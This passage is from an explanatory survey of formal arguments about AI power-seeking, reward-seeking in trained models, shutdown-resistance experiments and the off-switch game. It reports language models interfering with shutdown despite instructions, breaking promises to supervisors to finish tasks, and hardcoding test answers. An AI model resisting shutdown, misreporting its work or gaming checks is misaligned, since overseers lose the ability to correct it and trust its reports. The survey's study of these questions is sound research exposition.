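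Turner agreed that it disappears in such a model, but thought the model was strange. He objected that rewards spread evenly over action logs look nothing like the goals people would want to give a machine, and that the log would have to keep recording the robot's choices after the robot was destroyed. The critic replied that a log is only a tiny part of the world, and that any deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present implicitly contains such a log.

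Turner's more general answer was that modellers can't define the states however they like, because the agent's architecture and its environment together determine the MDP. This is a reasonable reply for a system with an explicit reward function, since anyone can read the code to see which differences affect the reward. But if a system's goals emerge from training, nobody can look up which differences matter to it. Turner also conceded that his conclusions depend somewhat on modelling choices, but argued that they hold under many reasonable ones.

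Another counterexample depends on how the states connect. A car is on a one-way street with five places in a row and can stop for good at any of them. The fifth place stands for shutdown. If the rewards are independent and uniform and the driver is very patient, POWER is $5/6$ at the first place and falls steadily to $1/2$ at the last. Staying at the first place preserves the most power, but it is optimal only if that place has the highest reward of the five. This happens one time in five, so most reward functions make it optimal to drive on and give up power.

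Turner replied that the theorem is still right about where the car ends up, because in four cases out of five it stops before the last place. Power-seeking and optimality go together at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. The choice between driving on and waiting is not such a fork, because a car that waits can still reach every place further along. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this condition better.

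The critic also questioned the example of the robot and the vase. For every final state with an intact vase, there is a matching one with a broken vase. Swapping the two turns any reward function that favors keeping the vase intact into one that favors breaking it, so neither final outcome is favored by a majority of reward functions. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, and that optimal agents might well break it later. That claim is much weaker than "optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase" suggests.

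### A model in which the agent's values are an input

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions and let the modeller choose the agent's values, so they avoid the question of what "most" goals favor. Their result about regions to which the agent is indifferent has a counterpart for regions it cares about. If a region's condition can change the agent's utility by at most $c$, and the agent can gain more than $c$ elsewhere by using the region's resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

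They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Destroying a 1 in any region releases a unit of energy, which the agent can spend on turning a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. Each region has a weight, which is how much the agent values each 1 there. If the region where people live has weight 1 and another region has weight 3, each transfer out of the human region gains the agent 2 per time step. If the weights are reversed, the agent gains by moving energy into the human region.

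Thorstad objects that nothing in the model makes the weight on the human region low, and that designers would presumably set it high. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial answer. The agent interferes with the human region whatever the weight, and they argue that this interference is unlikely to suit the people there, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's own preferences are independent of them. A large weight on a bad description of what people want could be worse than neglect. But this answer depends mostly on the difficulty of describing what people want, which, as Thorstad points out, the theorems don't address.

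### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He represents them as numbers assigned to worlds, which are complete ways that things could turn out. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are spread symmetrically around it. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, an agent with such desires is equally likely to prefer either act.

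Gallow nevertheless finds that the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its current desires and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list.

The tendency to leave less to chance comes from averaging. A gamble's expected utility is an average over several worlds, so it is less likely to be extreme than the utility of a single world. Suppose one act has a certain result, each of two others is a coin toss between two worlds, and no world is a possible result of more than one act. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. The certain act is also worst about 37% of the time. These tendencies are real, but they are far too weak to support a prediction that the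 agent will take over the world.

One objection is that comparing acts two at a time can hide a convergence. If nine of ten complete plans begin with "improve technology", random desires may be equally likely to favor either plan in any pair, but the best plan will still begin that way nine times out of ten. Another commenter thought that most random desires would make it valuable to gain control early in a game and use it later. Gallow replied that it matters whether the agent fixes a plan at the start or chooses again at each step, and was "not at all confident" about what random desires would produce in that case. Finding no tendency in one-off choices is therefore weak evidence about long sequences of choices.

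Gallow's findings on long sequences partly agree with those of Turner and colleagues, since both find a tendency to keep choices open. Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense. More options take longer to consider, and other people may resent whoever has them. According to Thorstad, he also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This seems to explain better why an agent would keep people alive than why it would leave them in charge, since it could still interact with people who had no power.

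Gallow also doubts the starting assumption, arguing that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some other desire picked from all the possible ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a different formal framework and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

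### Designers who cannot aim precisely

The best reply to the critics accepts that designers try to choose good goals, and adds that they sometimes miss. A tendency among unchosen goals would then matter whenever a miss occurs. Suppose designers give the agent a goal that favors shutdown with probability $p$, and otherwise it ends up with a random rearrangement of rewards over one off state and $n$ lasting on states. The probability that it avoids shutdown is

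$$(1-p)\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With $p=0.9$ this is 0.09 for nine on states and 0.0999 for 999. The count determines only the fraction on the right, which is close to 1 whenever $n$ is large. The value therefore depends almost entirely on how often designers miss and on whether a miss resembles a random rearrangement.

Training does sometimes produce behaviour that designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and lost reward for each dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and in a place with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures occur mostly in simple systems and are far smaller than a catastrophe would require. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave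 sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a good answer to a hypothetical question shows that a model can identify what people want, but not that it would act accordingly after heavy training towards some other target.

Neither of these misses looks like a random rearrangement, however. The agent with the keys learned a goal close to the intended one. More realistically, designers get the values roughly right, with a small chance of error for each outcome. Suppose there is a 1% chance, for each alternative to shutdown, that the agent overvalues it enough to prefer it. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent prefers at least one of them is about 9% with nine alternatives and 63% with a hundred. If the errors share a cause, such as a general failure to understand what people care about, the chance can stay at 1% however many alternatives there are.

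Thorstad's example of the old lady is persuasive because it resembles the second case. Somebody who understands why robbery is wrong doesn't need separate luck to avoid blackmail and murder. The power-seeking argument requires something closer to the first case, or a common cause that often fails. The theorems don't establish which of these holds, because their model includes no training process that could produce errors.

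## The dispute over whether trained AI systems resemble optimal policies

The power-seeking theorems concern the policies that are optimal for a given reward function. Developers who have a reward function get whatever policy their training process produces, which may be far from optimal or may pursue something other than the reward. Turner defended the use of optimal policies when he began this work, but he now considers them a misleading way to think about alignment.

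### An early objection

In an early online discussion of the theorems, a critic told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation to find. The critic compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as a skilled player in very simple games but isn't a form of skill. The critic also argued that it's possible to predict a system's behaviour without knowing the optimal policy. The critic knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but was sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, wouldn't take over the world.

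Turner replied that developers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. The critic pointed out that those proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state in a table, and that hardly any useful system works that way. Turner then defended optimal agents as a first approximation, like the spherical cow in physics. The critic answered that the simplification was so extreme that it changed the prediction, as if the cow had been given infinite weight and the model predicted a black hole instead of a cow rolling downhill.

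Turner had a better argument, which assumes only that the system is competent. People can see that most goals are easier to achieve if you aren't switched off, so a system at least as clever as people should see it too. This seems right for a system that plans to achieve a goal. But the critic also doubted that training reliably produces such systems. Neural networks might easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan for outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then score well without ever resisting shutdown.

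Turner later wrote in a note added to the discussion that the critic had been right, and that not listening had been "a serious error" which made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about agents that plan with their own utility function, but he no longer thinks they should be about optimal policies for a reward function.

### What reward does during training

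Turner's change of mind came with a broader argument, which he published in 2022, that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. He concentrated on policy-gradient algorithms, the family that developers now use for language models. In the simplest of them, the network has weights $w$, takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$. The algorithm then changes the weights by

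$$\Delta w=\alpha\, r\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a\mid s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation, and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. The reward only scales the step, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the other way. This update doesn't require the network to represent $r$, let alone aim to increase it.

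Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations got the rubbish there, such as recognising litter and steering towards it. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only strengthen a habit of pressing buttons, which its training so far has given it no reason to want. If it cares about full bins, it has a reason not to press the button.

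A trained policy can also miss the optimum because it never encounters the highest reward. Suppose the cleaning robot's flat, where the kitchen is worth 1, also has a cellar worth 10, and the untrained robot has a one-in-a-million chance of going there on any given run. Over 10,000 runs, it has at most about a 1% chance of ever seeing the cellar, and each reward in the kitchen makes it more likely to go back to the kitchen. A patient optimal policy goes to the cellar, but the trained robot almost always settles in the kitchen. Turner's example is a drug on the other side of the world. A learner that provably converges to the optimum must eventually travel there and take it, whereas people can decline to try it.

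A common reply is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that aim at it. Turner thinks the same argument would imply that people aim mainly to pass on their genes, since evolution selected them for doing so, but most people care mainly about other things. In a maze where the goal is also the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for going to red objects.

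By this standard, Turner judged that the 2021 paper "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal, and he added disclaimers to it. He remained proud of the paper, which he thought was well written within its scope, and did not disown its mathematics.

### Agents that search for reward

Other researchers think Turner overcorrected. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter, and cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gwern's main example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a search through possible continuations. With enough search, the branches reach the end of the game, where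 the actual reward replaces the network's estimates. Such programs will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because their reward depends on winning, not the margin.

Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from searching over learned estimates, so the system may be aiming at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for the power-seeking theorems, because their reward functions assign numbers to states, such as 1 to a won position. A program that aims only at winning maximises that function whether or not it also aims at the signal in its training code. The optimal-policy model therefore fits AlphaZero fairly well, as long as the states are board positions. But no board position represents somebody unplugging the computer, so the fit gives no reason to expect AlphaZero to resist shutdown.

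Language models are a harder case. Their developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods and without a search over rewards, which supports Turner's position. But he had pictured a learner that starts with no knowledge of reward, and language models are trained on text about it before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that he missed this. If a model already produces reasoning about how to get a high reward, and that reasoning works, training can strengthen it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses getting reward over finishing the task when it can't do both.

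A model that writes the expected answers to a set of tests into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well, but this doesn't show what it was aiming at. Even a model that writes "I should get a high reward" in its reasoning may be using a loose expression for doing well, or imitating stories about AI.

### Measuring whether models follow the grader

A model's grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, normally rewards what developers want, so a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs guide the model's behaviour.

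To separate the two, they trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and a company leadership that prefers single ones. For the other copy they reversed the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate an example. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader supposedly prefers them, and $R_2$ the share when the leadership does. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

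$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader.

The team first tried the method on models it had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users often appeared to side slightly with the grader. The team then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The growth was pronounced on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

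Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

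These results count against the view that reward merely shapes behaviour in the background. They don't establish that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, which would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. In the coding-style tests, the model could finish the task with either kind of quotation mark, so it didn't have to choose. In the promise test, it may have kept its promise partly because the documents drew attention to honesty. The results also don't show that the trained model is optimal, because a model can give great weight to its grader's approval and still be bad at working out how to get it.

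Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this effect. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to show that the o3 result was a fluke, but it does mean that one can't infer that a model seeks reward just because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

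### Which traits training favors

Several researchers have tried to explain why a trait spreads in some training runs and not in others. The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task involve thinking about the grader. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, and the rest earn 0.5. In a simplified training rule that multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by its reward, the new share is

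$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.5}\approx 0.23.$$

After ten rounds with the same rewards, the share is about 61%. The reward function has no term for thinking about the grader, but the trait spreads because it is correlated with success.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, expresses this generally. In the simplest case, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward. Here that is $0.016/0.52\approx 0.03$, which matches the rise from 20% to 23%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation built on this idea. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the experimenters varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with quality. Unrewarded traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

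*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking, using a toy model with many training environments. In each one, an agent can succeed through a skill specific to that environment or through a general habit of working out what gets rewarded. Practice improves both, but the general habit may carry over better between environments. With enough different environments, it can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This result assumes that the habit helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills. The model also classifies every attempt as using either a specific skill or the general habit and assumes that neither improves the other, which its author admits is unrealistic.

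Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework that breaks changes in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. But according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would reinforce about equally, and it's far from certain that any of them will arise.

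This approach gives a different forecast from a count of reward functions. A habit of avoiding shutdown spreads if it goes along with higher reward in the environments developers use, regardless of how many other reward functions would have favored it. If episodes in which the agent avoids shutdown score worse, the habit should become rarer, even in an environment where avoiding shutdown is optimal for 99% of rearranged rewards.

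### From optimality to retargetability

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli repaired the theorem in another way in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They noticed that the swap at the centre of the original proof needs an agent whose choices change in the right way when somebody rearranges its inputs, but that the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

Let $\theta$ be an input to some decision-making procedure, such as a list of rewards. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in the set $A$, and define $p(B\mid\theta)$ in the same way for a set $B$. The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one rearrangement $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

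$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(B\mid\phi\theta)>p(A\mid\phi\theta).$$

The same rearrangement turns every input that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. So, by the counting argument from the original proof, each orbit contains at least as many inputs that favor $B$ as inputs that favor $A$.

If there are $n$ suitable rearrangements and their results never coincide, at least $n$ times as many inputs favor $B$. This settles whether more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper left open.

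The robot with the states Off, Charging and Sweeping shows how little rationality this takes. Let $A$ contain Off and $B$ contain the two on states. Suppose the robot picks its destination at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. If Off has a reward of 3 and the other states have 1 and 2, the robot shuts down 67% of the time. The figure is 24% if Off has a reward of 2 and 9% if it has a reward of 1. Off is therefore more likely than the on states combined in two of the six arrangements and less likely in the other four, as for an optimal robot. A robot that always seeks the *lowest* reward also favors Off in two arrangements and the on states in four. A robot that shuts down whatever its rewards are isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

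For trained systems, $\theta$ can be the reward function that developers choose, and $p(A\mid\theta)$ the probability that training on it yields a policy that ends up in $A$. The agent no longer has to be optimal, and the reward doesn't have to become its goal. The modelling assumption that replaces optimality is that the whole training process responds to rearranged rewards with suitably rearranged behaviour.

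A modest bias in training can prevent retargetability. Suppose training makes the robot shut down unless some on state has a reward at least 2 higher than Off's. With the rewards 1, 2 and 3, the robot stays on only in the two arrangements where Off has a reward of 1, and shuts down in the other four. It still responds to its rewards, but it isn't retargetable from Off to the on states, because no rearrangement can turn four different cases into two without making some of them the same. Real training processes are also biased, since some behaviour is easier for a network to learn or discover.

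Turner and Tadepalli argue that retargetability will increase as training methods improve, because a useful method is one that developers can direct at many tasks. This is plausible for tasks people care about, but less clear for the strange reward functions that make up most of an orbit, which nobody has any reason to train on. They illustrate their theory with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, beginning with the player's first move, where the options are "down" and four other actions. For an agent that greedily picks the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favor one of the other actions as favor "down". This introductory example shows that the theorem's result depends on the number of alternatives, whether or not they confer any power.

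The repair also leaves the weighting problem where it was, because developers still don't pick reward functions at random.

### Goals that training leaves open

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to include the training process in the theorem. They considered only the goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, rather than all rearrangements of a reward function, and assumed that the agent learns one of these goals. Many different goals are compatible with those rewards, because training doesn't determine the reward of states the agent never visited. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

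Suppose the cleaning robot has learned the rewards of its dock, hall and kitchen, and its owner moves it to an office. There it can stay in any of nine unfamiliar rooms or let somebody switch it off permanently. Training has not determined the rewards of these ten outcomes. If every rearrangement of the ten rewards is equally likely, and all ten are higher than any reward the robot has learned, then a patient robot accepts shutdown one time in ten.

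This answers the critics better than the original theorem does, because it explains why designers' good intentions might not carry over to a new situation. Even carefully specified training rewards can leave the rewards there undetermined. But the number depends on the reward for shutdown being undetermined too. If the robot learned in training that shutdown is worth 2, and no unfamiliar room can be worth more than 1, it always accepts shutdown.

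The result also needs some distribution over the goals that training leaves open. A neural network extrapolates to unfamiliar states from what it has seen, rather than assigning them rewards at random, so it will probably give a new kitchen a value close to that of one it has seen. The result now depends on an assumption about how networks generalise instead of one about designers, and experiments can at least examine this directly.

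### Tests of shutdown resistance

Some experiments have tested directly whether language models resist being shut down. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models short mathematics problems on a computer, along with a notice that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Palisade later extended the tests to thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, while others hardly ever did. The rates also changed with the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt.

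Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, proposed a less alarming explanation. The models had received conflicting instructions to complete the problems and to let the machine shut down, and might have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. When the two researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini stopped interfering. Such a clarification should have had much less effect on an agent determined to survive. Their explanation works well for those two models but less well for the models in Palisade's later tests that interfered despite being told not to.

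Another possibility, suggested by the o3 experiments on reward-seeking, is that a model whose graders nearly always rewarded finished tasks keeps working because it expects that to score well. If so, it should resist shutdown less if it comes to believe that graders reward accepting shutdown. The method of Højmark and colleagues could test this.

On either explanation, the theorem's conclusion is true of some models in some settings, since those models did avoid shutdown, but neither explanation relies on the theorem's reasoning. Omohundro's chess robot is a closer match, because it has one particular task and can't finish it while switched off. His argument doesn't depend on how many reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

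Evidence for the theorem itself would have to relate shutdown avoidance to the number of outcomes that shutdown rules out. The theorem predicts that, if training is retargetable, the share of agents that avoid shutdown grows with that number. An experimenter could check this by training many copies of an agent on rearranged rewards. Palisade's tests varied the instructions given to finished models, so they can't show whether training is retargetable.

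## The off-switch game and the dispute over human judgement

Omohundro's chess robot has a fixed goal, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley proposed a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to do something bad. Their paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game and proves that such a robot does best to leave its off switch working. The proof assumes that the person never presses the switch by mistake, and much of the later work is about what happens when people do make mistakes.

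### The game

The robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room for its owner. The action is worth some amount $U$ to the owner, who knows what $U$ is. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act straight away, for a payoff of $U$. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
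- It can propose the action and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

The third choice is called deference. The robot and the owner always receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to maximise the owner's utility.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the owner lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U$. Waiting then has an expected utility of $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. A robot that doesn't wait can act or switch itself off, whichever is better on average. The incentive to defer is the difference:

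$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

The robot waits if $\Delta$ is positive. If $\Delta$ is negative, it acts when $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is positive and switches itself off when $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is negative.

The robot can gain from waiting only if the owner's choice depends on $U$. If nobody were at the switch but lightning hit it half the time, and acting were worth 2 on average, waiting to see whether lightning strikes would be worth only 1, so the robot should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by waiting for an event unrelated to $U$, and they compare this with earlier work on utility indifference. An owner is worth waiting for only if they stop bad actions more often than good ones.

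### Theorem 1

In the paper, a rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when $U\ge 0$. Theorem 1 has two parts. If the person is rational, then $\Delta\ge 0$, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot also thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, then $\Delta>0$, so waiting is strictly better.

The proof is short. Let $G=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and let $L=\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ be the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting brings both, so it is worth $G-L$. A rational person lets through all the good cases and stops all the bad ones, so waiting is worth $G$. Therefore

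$$\Delta=G-\max\{G-L,\,0\}=\min\{L,\,G\}.$$

Neither $G$ nor $L$ can be negative, which proves the first part. If $U$ can have either sign, $G$ and $L$ are both positive, which proves the second.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then $G=6$ and $L=4$, so acting is worth 2, waiting is worth 6 and the incentive to defer is 4. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot still defers, as the theorem implies, but the incentive has fallen to 0.1.

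### Listening and obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem in decision theory, according to which free information never leaves an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. The standard proof is I. J. Good's from 1967, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey and by Hosiasson. In symbols,

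$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}[f],$$

where $f$ ranges over the available actions and $E$ over the answers that the agent might hear. The left side is the value of choosing after the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because an agent that has heard the answer can still do whatever it would have done without it.

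The philosopher Sven Neth found a flaw in the analogy in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). A robot that defers can't hear the answer and then do as it likes, because a "no" switches it off. This makes no difference if the person is always right, since the robot would never want to overrule them, but it matters if the person sometimes errs. Suppose the robot that is 99% sure defers to a person who gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. The probability that the person correctly rejects a bad action is $0.01\times0.98=0.0098$, and the probability that they wrongly reject a good one is $0.99\times0.02=0.0198$. A "no" is therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as right, so the robot would prefer to go ahead despite it. The robot loses nothing by listening to this person, but it expects to lose 0.1 by obeying them, so it doesn't defer.

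### How many mistakes the result can tolerate

If the person errs at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $(1-e)G-eL$. In the first example this is $6-10e$. Acting is worth 2, so the robot defers only if $e$ is below 0.4. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is worth $9.9-10e$, and $e$ must be below 0.01. The general condition for deferring is

$$e<\frac{\min\{G,\,L\}}{G+L}.$$

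When a good action would help as much as a bad one would hurt, the robot compares its own error rate with the human's. A robot that is 99% sure expects to be wrong 1% of the time, so it defers only to someone who is wrong less often.

The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. Neth discusses an example from one of Russell's books, in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking is then worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18 if Alice never errs, and Rob should ask as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time. Neth then changes the range to between −10 and 90. Rob is now 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and if she wouldn't, the average loss is only 5. Booking is worth 40 and asking a perfect Alice is worth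 40.5, so Rob should book without asking if she errs more than about 1.2% of the time.

A large possible loss has the opposite effect. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, then $G=9.9$ and $L=5$, and the robot defers to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. So a robot can be very confident that an action is good and still defer to a fairly unreliable person, if it accounts for how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

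Neth observes that however small the person's error rate is, some robot will be confident enough not to defer. Assuming the person is perfectly rational therefore does little harm when the robot is very unsure or the possible loss is large. When the robot is confident and sees little to lose, the assumption is crucial in Solow's sense, because a small departure from it reverses the conclusion.

### Noisy choice and Theorem 2

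Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem in their own paper, which calls the assumption of a rational person untenable in many situations. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, and write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler "a big red ...". The car has very good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

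To study such cases, they model a person who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that this person lets the robot go ahead is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how noisy the person's choices are. (The $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the error rate.) With $\beta=5$, the person wrongly rejects an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12% of the time. In the example where the robot is 60% sure, waiting for this person is worth 4.8, so the robot defers. If it is 99% sure, waiting is worth 8.7 and acting 9.8, so it acts.

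Theorem 2 covers noisy choice and other patterns of error, on the assumption that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It gives the incentive to defer as

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, which measures how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if its best guess were overridden just as often by something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning. The first term is the benefit of having a person at the switch instead. It is large when the robot is very uncertain about $U$ and the person's choices respond strongly to it.

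The formula follows from a standard fact about the normal distribution, that $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-\mu\,(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)])$, and $1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$ is the probability that the person presses the switch. (The printed proof swaps the cases of positive and negative $\mu$ at one step, but the theorem itself is right.)

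Suppose that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 and that the person errs 5% of the time, regardless of the stakes. The probability of approval then jumps from 5% to 95% at $U=0$ and is flat everywhere else. The first term is about 2.18 and the second about 1.93, so the robot defers. If the person errs 10% of the time, the terms are about 1.94 and 2.27, so the robot acts without asking.

A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from the person, and the first term disappears. The paper proves that waiting is then optimal only if the person is rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reached the same conclusion with a robot that has to learn a person's tastes from examples of their choices. They simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy choices between pairs of options. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's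 tastes never deferred, while robots that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

### The cost of extra uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making the robot as unsure as possible, even though these results might seem to support doing so. They argue that a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't tell which action to propose.

Suppose a robot has two possible actions, one worth +10 and the other −10, and a hint that identifies the good one 90% of the time. It can propose only one action, to a person who never errs. If it trusts the hint, it proposes the good action 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 9. Acting on the hint without asking is worth 8, so the incentive to defer is 1. If its designers make it ignore the hint, the incentive rises to 5, because the robot now estimates that acting is worth 0 and waiting 5. But it proposes the good action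 only half the time, so its owner gets 5 instead of 9. If there were ten possible actions and only one was good, the owner of a robot that ignores the hint would get just 1.

The paper's simulations show the same pattern. A designer builds a robot for customers whose tastes vary, and the robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful to the customer, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

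### Two kinds of mistake

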